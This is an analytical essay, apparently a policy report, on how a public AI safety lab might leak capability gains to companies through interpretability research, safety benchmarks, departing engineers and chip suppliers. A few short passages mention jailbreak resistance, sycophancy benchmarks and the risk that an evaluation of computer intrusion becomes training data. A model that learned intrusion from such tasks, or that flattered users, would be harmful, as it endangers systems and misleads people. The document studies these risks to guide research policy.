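Interpretability researchers study how a model computes its answers. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find earlier uses of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to follow again. After reading "Ada Lovelace" once, a model with induction heads tends to continue the next "Ada" with "Lovelace". The Anthropic researchers argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

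Almost all leading language models are transformers, which use a process called attention to compare each fragment of text with every earlier one. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples this work. State-space models keep a running summary instead, so the work grows only a little faster than the length, but they had been worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used tests from the induction-head research to find out why. In these tests, a tiny model reads a string of symbols and must recall the symbol that followed a marker, or the value paired with a key. Two existing state-space designs did badly, so the researchers built a new layer, H3, that could remember what followed a marker and compare symbols that were far apart.

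| | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall after a marker (% correct) | 35.6 | 6.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall by key (% correct) | 86.0 | 78.0 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Perplexity on real text (lower is better) | 24.9 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next fragments that the model is choosing between. H3 closed most of the perplexity gap with the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer, reaching 19.6. But the same hybrid with Gated State Spaces in place of H3 reached 19.8, so most of the hybrid's gain came from mixing in attention, an idea that owed little to interpretability.

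Architecture researchers may have gained more from the tests themselves. *Mamba* (2023) applied the same induction test to a later state-space design. A two-layer model trained on strings of 256 symbols still recalled perfectly on strings of over a million. The test takes almost no compute, so researchers can reject bad designs early. It is also narrow, because it checks recall only once, at a fixed place in each string, while real text can require recall anywhere.

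*Interpretability externalities case study*, a LessWrong post, presents H3 as the first real example of a previously mostly theoretical danger. One commenter replied that no capability gain inspired by interpretability had reached the best models, and that hand-designed structure usually stops helping as networks grow. That reply is now slightly out of date, because IBM and Nvidia have since released open models that combine Mamba layers with attention. These models trail the leaders, though, and induction heads deserve only a small part of the credit.

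The H3 paper had already helped prompt a wider argument about whether to publish interpretability research. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan weighed the case for secrecy. Interpretability research might produce a better model design directly, inspire one, or give engineers tools that show sooner whether a model has learned something. But alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and outsiders can't join or criticise work they can't see. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended that researchers show the riskiest findings to a small trusted circle first and publish the rest widely.

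Some researchers replied that even this was too cautious, because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities that each published finding should help safety more than it helps anything else. Another said that nobody could align a network without understanding it well enough to improve it, so anyone who solves alignment will have learned most of what it takes to build strong AI. On that view, interpretability research avoids advancing capabilities only in its early stages. A third commenter said he would rather have capabilities six months further ahead in five years, with good tools for looking inside models available to everyone, than avoid that speedup and not have the tools.

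*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay defending the field, credits sustained study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. But it counts informal analysis by model builders as part of that study, and companies will continue that work whether or not a government lab publishes anything. The lab would add most where it has something outside researchers lack, such as full access to the internals of a very large model. Publishing tools as weak as those of 2023 would do little for capabilities or safety, so the lab would face difficult decisions about publication only if its tools improved.

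### Do safety tests measure capability?

One way to find safety research that does little to improve capabilities is to check which safety scores rise by themselves as models get better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this with 26 chat models. It put their scores on 12 ordinary tests, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, on the same scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. This mix captured about 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's score on it became its capabilities score.

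Ren and colleagues ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. The ordinary tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with each other. They treated anything under 40 per cent as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (%) |
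|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would like | 78.7 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that get round safeguards | −31.4 |
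| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

Around half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones would. The scoring method can matter as much as the subject. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, because the formula also rewards being right. A measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1 per cent correlation with accuracy.

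These correlations compare whole models, so they don't prove that a method which raises a safety score will also raise capability. A bigger model may avoid misconceptions because it knows more. But when a safety score correlates strongly with capability, the easiest way for researchers to raise it will often be to make the model better in general. They would also be working on a problem that companies solve anyway by spending more on training. Resistance to jailbreaks and honesty towards a user who is wrong didn't improve with that spending, so a public lab could contribute more to safety by working on them, while giving companies less help with capability.

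The study's models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which were released in spring 2024, before reasoning models existed. Companies have since worked hard to prevent jailbreaks, and the correlation may be quite different now. Ren and colleagues advise developers to measure it again whenever training methods change. They also left out interpretability because it had no established benchmarks, so the study can't settle the argument over induction heads.

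One explanation for why capability work gets labeled as safety research is that people assume whatever a safety team produces is safety research, companies like to look responsible, and researchers write what grantmakers want to read. A government lab would have a safety mandate for everything it did, so people could very easily assume that all its work was safety research.

### When a test becomes a training target

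GPQA was designed to provide questions hard enough for experiments on how people can get truthful answers from AI systems that know more than they do. Companies now quote GPQA scores as a measure of general scientific ability, and they try to raise those scores because customers compare them.

Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, as open source in May 2024. An Inspect test consists of a set of tasks, a procedure that lets the model attempt them (often with tools, on a sealed-off computer) and a scorer that grades the results. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models needs the same parts. An engineer could use the scores to train a model, and a test of whether the model can break into a computer would then teach it to do so.

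There is no well-documented public case of a company training on Inspect tasks, but developers rarely say which tasks they train on, so the lack of a known case isn't strong evidence that it hasn't happened. Evaluation tasks do sometimes get into training data by accident, as they did in some of the datasets that imitated DeepSeek-R1.

Most test suites are also small. TruthfulQA has 817 questions and MT-Bench has 80, while even a modest reinforcement-learning run uses many thousands of problems. A company could gain more by writing thousands of similar tasks with the same kind of scorer than by training on the test questions themselves. Leading companies already build such tasks in bulk, so a public suite would mainly help smaller developers, or companies that had not thought to train the skill it tests. A lab can lower the risk by publishing the testing software and keeping its most sensitive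 tasks private.

### Favouring protection over danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, since they can rarely stop a technology altogether. This idea, called differential technology development, gives a clear answer in easy cases. For example, a better defence against jailbreaks that leaves a model's other abilities unchanged deserves funding and wide publication, while a faster optimiser does not belong in a safety programme.

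The principle favours publishing a finding that saves safety researchers six months of work and brings dangerous systems one month closer. RLHF is harder to classify because well-informed people's estimates of how much it sped up AI range from a few days to a couple of months, and nobody has measured how much it helped safety. If Christiano's argument about sudden catching up is right, the acceleration could even be a benefit, because a small one now might prevent a larger and more abrupt one later.

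A safeguard against misuse could also speed up the industry in a way that benchmarks don't measure. Even if it adds nothing to a model's abilities, it may remove the company's main reason for not releasing the model. The company then earns money sooner and spends some of it on the next model. This isn't a reason to withhold the safeguard, since companies would otherwise release models without it, but the lab should include this effect when it estimates how much its work speeds up the industry.

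The benefits are just as hard to forecast. Christiano expected the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but his estimate of the model size was off by about a factor of a hundred. He thinks the best argument that his early work achieved little is that people could have waited for larger models. A government lab with frontier models could test such methods at the size where they begin to work, which is a strong argument for building one. It would also learn earlier than a university could which methods improve commercial models.

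## Engineers who move to companies

Even if a government lab publishes nothing and keeps its logs and weights secret, many of its staff will eventually work elsewhere, and engineers will take their skills with them. Hiring is also the most likely way for companies to learn what papers leave out.

### What an engineer learns by running large jobs

Suppose the error in a training run on 4,096 chips suddenly jumps. The engineer can wait for it to fall again, go back to the last saved version, restart with smaller corrections to the model, or skip the text that seems to have caused the jump. At $2 per chip-hour, each hour of delay costs about $8,000, or $200,000 on 100,000 chips. A manual can list these options, but engineers learn which one to choose by seeing many such jumps and sometimes choosing badly.

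Small experiments need a similar kind of judgement. Falcon is a family of language models from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research body in Abu Dhabi. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team tested changes on models of 1 to 3 billion weights, which took a night or a few days to train on 32 to 64 chips. Models that small score close to chance on many benchmarks, so a difference between two of them may be noise. The team therefore repeated the same training with different random starts and different samples of text, measured how much the scores on more than 50 tasks varied between runs, and kept 11 tasks whose scores were steady.

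Someone who reads the paper gets the list of 11 tasks, but an engineer who did the work can also draw up a new list for a different model and knows how far to trust it. Even a good list misses some problems, such as one Almazrouei and colleagues mention with compact number formats, which appears only at about 6 billion weights.

Some of what makes a training run succeed isn't written down because nobody understands it. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that some experiments do very well for reasons nobody can explain, while some ordinary-looking runs disappoint and need a long investigation. Expertise is also divided. One person understands numerical stability, another reinforcement learning and another images, so an engineer who leaves takes only part of the necessary knowledge. Meta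 hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but jhallard judged in early 2026 that it still hadn't caught back up with the leaders. A company may need several people who are used to working together.

Engineers also remember which experiments failed. A confidentiality agreement can prevent an engineer from handing over a list of them, but she is unlikely to propose an experiment she has already watched fail, and no employer can easily detect when she avoids one for this reason.

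### Into the lab and out again

A new lab has to hire its first experienced engineers from companies, because almost nobody else has run training jobs at frontier scale. Hammond planned to borrow these engineers. Today's government institutes also recruited from companies, even though they only test models. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, founded a research non-profit and then became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.

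People who have moved from government AI safety institutes to companies have probably brought little know-how about training so far. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, but her background is in law and economic policy. Technical staff who leave these institutes know a lot about how models fail and how to test them, which is useful to a company's safety team, but they have not worked on a frontier training run there. There seem to be no public counts of such moves, so it is hard to say how common they are.

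An institute that trained its own models would have more knowledge to lose when its engineers left. Suppose an engineer leaves Google for such a lab in 2027 and joins Anthropic in 2030. Anthropic gets what she learned at the lab and some of what she learned at Google. But without the lab, she might have moved straight from Google to Anthropic, or spent those three years on Google's larger clusters. Her time at the lab helps Anthropic only if it taught her things a company would not have, or made her more willing to move. Google also loses three years of her work, which counts against any speed-up.

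A physicist or new graduate who would never have used a large cluster without the lab adds to the small number of people who can train large models.

She will also have strong reasons to leave. In 2025 Britain's institute advertised technical posts at between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service. At companies, jhallard reckons, a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. Packages like Meta's far exceed any government pay scale, even when spread over several years. Few of the lab's staff would get such offers, so for most the pay gap would be much smaller, though still large enough to matter. A European lab might well recruit in Paris, where Sifted reports that start-ups such as Mistral, Poolside and H are hiring in large numbers while the big technology companies offer large sums to keep their best engineers.

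Public research has been losing the competition for AI talent for years. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, about 41 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2011, and about as many went into academia. By 2022, 71 per cent went into industry and 20 per cent into academia. These figures cover only first jobs, so they don't measure how many people leave a public lab after a few years.

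Researchers don't choose jobs on pay alone, though. OpenAI recruited excellent researchers while it was a non-profit, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety when that looked like a financial mistake. According to jhallard, many of the most important researchers are already so rich that they care more about the mission than about another million dollars. A safety lab would appeal to these people and might keep them longer than its salaries would lead one to expect. Those who did leave would probably prefer to join company safety teams, but the work of those teams also improves products, as RLHF did.

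### Three public projects and their people

Governments have already paid for several large training projects, and their staff have had time to move on. The table lists the best-known moves.

| Person | Public project | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Jie Tang | Led Wu Dao (Beijing, 2021) | Zhipu, which he co-founded in 2019 |
| Zhilin Yang | Wu Dao's language model | Moonshot AI, which he co-founded in 2023 |
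| Julien Launay, Daniel Hesslow, Baptiste Pannier | Falcon (Abu Dhabi, 2022–23) | Hugging Face, then their own start-up, Adaptive ML |
| Guilherme Penedo | RefinedWeb, the text used for Falcon | Hugging Face |
| Teven Le Scao | BLOOM (France, 2022) | Mistral |

An engineer's move from the public project to a company doesn't prove that the company used anything from the project. Better evidence would be a method, dataset or piece of code that appears first in the project and later in the company's work.

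### Wu Dao

Wu Dao was a series of very large models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute. Its second version had 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3. According to Tsinghua University, Tang, a professor there and a vice director of the academy, led the project, and he and his team created Zhipu to develop Wu Dao's uses further.

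According to LabIndex's *Jie Tang (唐杰)*, an entry in a directory of AI researchers, Tang co-founded Zhipu in June 2019 as a spin-off from his research group at the university. Wu Dao came out almost two years later, so the company was not a product of that project. The same people were running both the company and the public project, so they could apply what they learned in one to the other without changing jobs.

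The best evidence of continuity is GLM, a way of training a language model to fill in blanks in a text. Tang, Yang and several colleagues published it in 2021, during the Wu Dao period. Tang later co-wrote the report on GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion weights, and Zhipu still sells models under the GLM name. Companies often keep a name after replacing the technology behind it, so the current models may have little in common with the 2021 design, but the link from public research to commercial product is clear. Zhipu has also made Tang rich. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and LabIndex quotes a Forbes estimate from March that puts his fortune at $1.9 billion.

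Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has a weaker link to Wu Dao. LabIndex's *Yang Zhilin* credits Moonshot's founder, Yang, with leading development of Wu Dao's language model, but Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) lists the academy only as a previous affiliation. Yang also gained expertise elsewhere. He studied under Tang as an undergraduate, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, interned at Google and Meta, and co-wrote two well-known papers on language models. He had already co-founded a company, Recurrent AI, by the time of Wu Dao.

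His co-founder there, Zhang Yutao, is now Moonshot's chief technology officer. Zhang did his doctorate under Tang and worked on an academic search engine, according to Tech Buzz China's *ZHANG Yutao (张宇韬)* (2026). These ties come from the university and would exist even if nobody had built Wu Dao. The project may have given Yang his first experience of training at very large scale, but that is a guess, and no public evidence shows that Moonshot used anything from it. Tang and Yang have stayed in touch. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* lists both as speakers at a meeting that Tsinghua and Zhipu hosted in January.

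### Falcon and RefinedWeb

Many of the people who worked on Falcon were company employees from the start, so it is a weaker example of state lab staff leaving for industry than it first appears. In December 2021, TII signed an agreement with LightOn, a Paris start-up, to build a computing platform for large models (TII, 2021). *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) lists nine authors, five of whom worked for LightOn, including Penedo and all three founders of Adaptive ML. A French company's employees therefore gained much of the experience from a large project that Abu Dhabi paid for.

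The project also increased the supply of skilled people. Penedo had trained as an aerospace engineer. Pannier did his doctorate in the French nuclear industry, worked at a Samsung AI lab and joined LightOn in 2021, according to *Baptiste Pannier*, his speaker biography for a conference. He became a key contributor to the software that spread Falcon's training over about 4,000 chips. The team started writing its software in August 2022 and began training that December. Very few engineers outside the largest companies had worked on a training run of that size.

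All four later worked at Hugging Face, and three of them then started Adaptive ML. Kahn (2024), in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million*, reports that the company had nine employees and was valued at about $100 million. Its software lets businesses adjust an existing model using the reactions of their own staff and customers. The Falcon paper covers pre-training and leaves this kind of tuning for later, so the start-up wasn't selling the method its founders had used in Abu Dhabi. It did offer to run reinforcement learning for customers who find that difficult, and the founders' experience of keeping a 4,096-chip job going plausibly helped with this. They certainly brought a reputation, as the investor who led the funding round said their technical expertise had impressed him.

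After joining Hugging Face, Penedo helped to build FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) write in *The FineWeb Datasets* that their basic filtering used part of the setup from RefinedWeb. They blocked adult sites by address and kept pages that a language detector rated at least 65 per cent likely to be English, the same threshold as in RefinedWeb. They also followed RefinedWeb in comparing short runs of words to find nearly identical pages.

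The team had to change the earlier recipe, though. The raw text came from 96 snapshots of the web, and the team first removed duplicates across all of them together. This discarded as much as 90 per cent of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on the result scored far below one trained on RefinedWeb. When the team removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained and the model matched RefinedWeb. In one old snapshot, the pages the first method had removed were better than the pages it had kept, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords.

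The team needed more than 70 test models and about 80,000 chip-hours to work this out, or roughly $160,000 at $2 an hour. Hiring someone who had built the earlier dataset didn't remove the need for experiments. He probably helped the team choose them, but the RefinedWeb paper was public, so a group without him could have started from the same recipe. It is hard to say how much Hugging Face gained from hiring him and how much from reading his paper.

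Penedo's website lists his later work on FineWeb2, which extends the data to more than 1,000 languages, and on part of Hugging Face's Open-R1. The developers of Apertus helped build FineWeb2 and trained their model on it, so methods first developed with Abu Dhabi's money reached a Swiss public project through a company.

The leading companies probably learned less from Falcon. Its developers claimed in 2023 that their largest model was among the three best in the world, but they estimated that open models were about 18 months behind closed ones in training compute. Leading companies already employed people who had worked at greater scale.

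### BLOOM

In 2022, an international group of researchers coordinated by Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, a statement from the French national research centre (CNRS), stresses that the design, data catalogue and training log were public. Any company could read the log, so departing engineers had fewer secrets to take with them.

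Companies hired engineers who had worked on BLOOM. Teven Le Scao, the BLOOM paper's first author, joined Mistral and worked on Mistral 7B, according to LLMpeople's *Teven Le Scao*. Lucile Saulnier and Thomas Wang, who also worked on Mistral 7B, had worked on BLOOM too. Three people is a large share of a young company's research team. But Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and two of them had just helped build Meta's LLaMA, a more efficient model than BLOOM, so the company would have known how to train a good model without these three hires.

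Outsiders can't tell what Mistral took from BLOOM, because the company doesn't describe its training data. Penedo and colleagues cite Mistral's Mixtral as an open model whose data the public knows very little about. The BLOOM veterans may mainly have brought lessons about what to change. For example, by later standards BLOOM had far too many weights for the amount of text it was trained on.

The clearest borrowing from BLOOM is in Falcon. Before training BLOOM, Le Scao and his colleagues compared many model designs on Jean Zay. Almazrouei and colleagues cite this work when they argue that a model's design matters little compared with its data, and it helped them decide to concentrate on data and efficient use of chips. The founding team of the start-up Adaptive ML contributed to both models, according to Silicon Canals' *Adaptive ML Raises $20M to Help Companies Build Unique GenAI Experiences*.

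Companies were therefore involved in all three projects before anyone resigned. A government lab that restricted its employees' next jobs but brought in contractors or company partners would leave companies a major way to learn from its work.

### When a company hires a team

In February 2015 Carnegie Mellon University (2015) announced a partnership with Uber. The company's engineers were to work with university staff on mapping and self-driving vehicles, partly at the National Robotics Engineering Center, which did contract research for government and industry. Within months Uber had hired about 40 of the centre's staff. Kell (2015), in *This may be Uber's most controversial move yet*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of six principal investigators and 34 engineers out of more than 100 staff. Some received offers worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Futurism's *Uber gutted Carnegie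 Mellon's top robotics lab to build self-driving cars* puts the number at about 50, or a third of the staff.

The centre's projects had brought in an average of $27 million a year. Reuters' *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016) reports that after the departures the university projected $14 million for the next year and $17 million for the year after. Scientists who led funded projects had left and were hard to replace. Uber gave the university $5.5 million for robotics staff and students. A year after the partnership was announced, the two had done no joint projects, though the university had won four new federal projects worth over $11 million.

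The hiring sped up Uber's work. Motherboard reports that the company's robot cars were driving around Pittsburgh in 2016, a little over a year later. But Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 without having built a commercial robotaxi service, so a strong team didn't guarantee success.

An episode like this would hurt a safety lab in two ways. The company would get a working team, with shared habits that a single recruit can't bring, and some of the lab's safety research would stop. A partnership also helps a company see which people to hire. According to Reuters, though, Uber's partnership with the University of Arizona, on similar technology, led to funded research without Uber hiring any university staff.

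### What studies of job moves have measured

Economists have studied job moves far more systematically, mostly among companies. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) looked at where the patents citing important semiconductor inventions came from. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, the citing patents were closer to the original than other patents in the field were, a sign that knowledge was spreading locally. In other regions they were not. Almeida and Kogut then traced the patent holders' careers and found that knowledge spread locally where engineers moved between local firms. Published patents are available everywhere, so this suggests that the engineers carried knowledge the patents didn't contain.

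In *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth*, Tambe and Hitt (2014) used a large database of online CVs to track which firms hired computer specialists from which others. They found that firms became more productive when their recruits came from firms that had invested heavily in information technology. Over two decades, this effect added 20 to 30 per cent as much to productivity growth as the firms' own investment in technology. Moves by workers in other occupations had no such effect, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because the firms were similar to each other.

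Those numbers are for established technology spreading through the whole economy. A government lab's former staff might matter more to a start-up with no experience of large clusters, and much less to a company that already has hundreds of experts.

In *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?* (2005), Jarle Møen found that technical staff at research-intensive Norwegian firms earned less than similar workers early in their careers and more later on. In effect, they paid for their training through lower wages and earned the return later. Companies that hired them therefore paid for much of the value of their knowledge, which makes the spillover smaller by economists' strict definition. But the knowledge still reaches the company whoever pays for it, so this is little reassurance to anyone worried about the speed of AI. A low-paid government lab might even attract people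 who treat it as a training course.

None of the three studies covers moves out of a public lab, or a technology that changes as quickly as AI. Companies are also trying to automate much of the work that gives engineers their experience. If they succeed, jhallard expects influence inside companies to shift from researchers to executives, although nobody knows whether the last few dozen experts can be replaced. If AI systems could diagnose failing training runs on their own, an engineer's experience with such failures would be worth less to a new employer. Government labs would then have less reason to worry about resignations, but more reason to guard the training logs such systems could learn from.

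## Computing know-how and the lab's suppliers

Companies could also learn from the lab even if none of its engineers left. A lab that trains large models has to buy chips, networking equipment and storage, and its staff would spend years working with the manufacturers to solve problems. Those manufacturers also sell to AI companies, so a fix they develop for the lab may end up in commercial data centres.

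### Keeping 50,000 chips busy

In a large training run, each chip handles a small share of the text or a small part of the model. Every few seconds the chips must combine their results, and none can continue until all have finished. One slow chip or faulty cable therefore holds up the rest. The network matters almost as much as the chips, and engineers try to place chips that exchange the most data close together.

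A cluster usually runs many smaller experiments alongside the main job. A program called a scheduler manages the queue, tracks which machines are healthy, and starts each job on all its machines at once. If a job needs 1,000 machines and only 900 are free, a poor scheduler leaves the 900 idle until the other 100 are available, while a good one uses them for short experiments that will finish by then.

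Machines also break. Suppose each chip, with the cables and memory attached to it, fails once in five years on average. A cluster of 50,000 chips then has a failure about every 53 minutes, and many of those failures stop the whole job. Engineers protect the run by saving a copy of the model at intervals and restarting from the latest copy. If they save too often, the chips spend their time saving, and if they save too rarely, each failure destroys more work. Supercomputing engineers have used a rule of thumb for this since the 1970s:

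best interval between saves = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a copy takes two minutes, the best interval between saves is about 14.5 minutes, and the cluster loses about 28 per cent of its time to saving and to repeating lost work. With storage ten times as fast, the interval falls to under five minutes and the loss to about 9 per cent. At $2 per chip-hour, the difference is worth about $450,000 a day. Real clusters lose less than this because engineers have also developed ways to save copies in the background and keep spare machines ready.

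Code that runs fast on one company's chips can be slow on another's. The Exascale Computing Project was a $1.8 billion programme in which the US Department of Energy prepared software and suppliers for the first American computers able to do a billion billion calculations a second. Douglas Kothe, who led the project, writes in his retrospective *Exascale Computing Project* (2025) that most of the work of moving a scientific program to graphics chips goes into reorganising the code to suit them. Many of the project's teams first wrote code for one maker's chips, then moved to libraries such as Kokkos and RAJA, which let the same program run on several makers' chips. The department's nuclear weapons laboratories had developed both libraries, and anyone can download them.

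### Slurm, from Livermore to Nvidia

Free software is the simplest way for a public buyer to pass on what it has learned. In the early 2000s, engineers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, wrote a scheduler called Slurm for their own clusters and released the code. In 2010 Slurm's developers founded SchedMD to support it. heise online's *Nvidia acquires open-source provider SchedMD* reports that the company was based in Livermore and had 40 employees. Users got Slurm free and paid SchedMD for engineering and maintenance.

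Nvidia bought SchedMD in December 2025 for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025). The two companies had worked together for more than a decade. In its announcement, Nvidia promised to keep Slurm open and available for other makers' hardware. If Nvidia changes its mind, Slurm's licence lets anyone keep developing the existing code, but they would have to find engineers who know it as well as SchedMD's do.

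There seems to be no independent count of how many AI developers use Slurm. Nvidia says Slurm runs on more than half of the world's ten fastest supercomputers and more than half of the fastest hundred, but many of those machines do scientific simulation. Nvidia also says that developers of large models use it for training, but doesn't give a number. One SchedMD customer, CoreWeave, rents clusters to AI companies, so a single installation there can serve several developers.

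Slurm is still the clearest example of public computing know-how reaching the AI industry through software. It probably saved small AI companies a good deal of work, and engineers who joined them from universities and national laboratories already knew how to use it. The case that it sped up frontier development is weaker, because a leading company without Slurm would have adopted something else or written its own. Kubernetes, which came out of Google, does a similar job, and OpenAI has used it for large research clusters.

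The Exascale Computing Project produced many more free tools, including Spack, which installs scientific software and its dependencies. It also paid for improvements to LLVM, a set of tools that turns programs into instructions for chips. AI companies rely on LLVM, so they gained something from this. But Kothe estimates that less than 5 per cent of the project's money went on AI, which would be under $90 million. It took six months to persuade the department to start any formal AI work, which began by giving eight laboratories $500,000 each. The project's leaders thought it naive to try anything as ambitious as training large general models. Kothe now wonders whether they could have worked on the inefficiency of AI training. That work might have taught companies much more.

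### Paying chip makers to solve a problem

A public buyer can also pay suppliers to invent something it needs. The Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Department of Energy did this through a series of programmes from 2012. Existing processors would have needed far too much electricity to reach the speed the department wanted, and no network or storage system was fast enough.

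| Programme | Awarded | Government money ($ million) | Companies | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward 1 | 2012 | 62.5 | AMD, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, Whamcloud | Processors, memory and storage |
| DesignForward 1 | 2013 | 25.4 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Networks between processors |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | 99.2 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Memory and complete servers |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | 10 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel | Whole systems |
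| PathForward | 2017 | 258 | AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Turning designs into products |

The PathForward contracts ran for three years. The companies had to pay at least 40 per cent of the total cost, which brought the total to at least $430 million (Department of Energy, 2017). Kothe later put the government's share at over $280 million. In return for their contribution, the companies kept the intellectual property. The department wanted products that other customers would also buy, because a chip that only national laboratories use is very expensive to keep developing. By October 2021 the six companies had completed all 267 milestones in their contracts, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Non-Proprietary Companion to the Q1 CY2021 PathForward Final Assessment*.

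Besides signing off the milestones, laboratory staff gave chip makers "proxy apps", small programs that imitate the most demanding parts of a much larger one, such as the way it moves data through memory. The makers ran these on simulations of chips that hadn't been built yet, and the two sides adjusted the code and the chip design together. An AI lab that wanted a better chip would have to write a proxy for its own training run. The proxy would reveal details such as the lab's number formats and how it divides a model among chips, which the chip maker could use to advise its other customers.

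Several products came out of this work. Cray, which HPE bought in 2019, developed the Slingshot network that connects all three of the department's first exascale machines. Intel developed DAOS, an open-source storage system, for the Aurora machine at Argonne National Laboratory. AMD developed the processor designs behind Frontier, which in 2022 became the first announced exascale computer. Frontier used 14.5 megawatts for each billion billion calculations a second, below the target of 20. AMD also built the MI300A, which puts an ordinary processor and a graphics processor in one package, for the El Capitan machine at Livermore.

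The MI300A is the product most closely connected to commercial AI, because AMD sells a similar chip, the MI300X, to companies that run large models. AMD began considering such a design in the early programmes, about a decade before the MI300A went on sale. Other ideas that AMD explored with public money did not lead to products.

It is unclear how much of this would have happened anyway. Matthew Bolitho of Nvidia told the Exascale Computing Project that PathForward gave the company a mandate to start work on technologies it had been thinking about for the future. By his account the programme sped up that work, but nobody has estimated by how much, and the people who praise the programmes in the article either ran them or worked for companies that received the money. If the six companies had shared the PathForward money equally, each would have got about $14 million a year, while Nvidia was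 spending roughly $1.8 billion a year on research. The money must have mattered far more to Cray, which was much smaller. It may also have mattered to AMD, and a stronger AMD gives AI companies a second source of chips.

Public money has had larger effects on chip making, for example through research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to print the most advanced chips. But that research took much longer than a purchasing programme and involved far more.

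### What CERN's suppliers learned

The best measurements of what suppliers learn come from CERN, which bought magnets, electronics, cooling systems and much else for the Large Hadron Collider between 1995 and 2008. An early survey of 154 suppliers found that 38 per cent had designed new products as a result of their contracts and 44 per cent reported learning something technical. These figures may be too high, because companies that gained from working with CERN may have been more likely to answer and managers may have given CERN too much credit.

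Castelnovo, Florio and colleagues, in *The economic impact of technological procurement for large-scale research infrastructures*, used company accounts instead. CERN's records listed 1,296 suppliers with at least one order above 10,000 Swiss francs, and about 360 of them had usable accounts for 1991 to 2014. The researchers compared each company before and after its first order, allowing for differences between countries, industries and years. After the first order, companies tended to file more patents and become more productive and, eventually, more profitable. The link was stronger for companies that supplied advanced technology, and mostly too weak to distinguish from chance for those that sold CERN off-the-shelf products.

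*Overcoming the innovation threshold through innovative public procurement* (Bastianin, Castelnovo and Zirulia, 2025) examines whether supplying CERN led companies that had never patented anything to file a first patent. Of the 741 such suppliers studied, 158 did so after starting to work with CERN. An effect on patenting appeared only three to seven years after the first order. It was strongest in the sixth year, when a supplier was about 9 per cent more likely to start patenting than a similar company that had not yet begun supplying CERN. The study found no such effect in the two years before the order, which suggests that CERN was not simply choosing companies that were about to patent anyway.

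They then matched 640 suppliers with 2,968 American and Japanese companies of similar age and size in the same industries, and estimated this equation:

rate of first patents = baseline × e^(a × supplier + b × after + c × supplier × after + other factors)

Here "supplier" is 1 for CERN's suppliers and 0 for the others, and "after" is 1 once the supplier has its first order. The extra change among suppliers after the order, c, was between 0.44 and 0.62, so working with CERN raised the rate by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.9.

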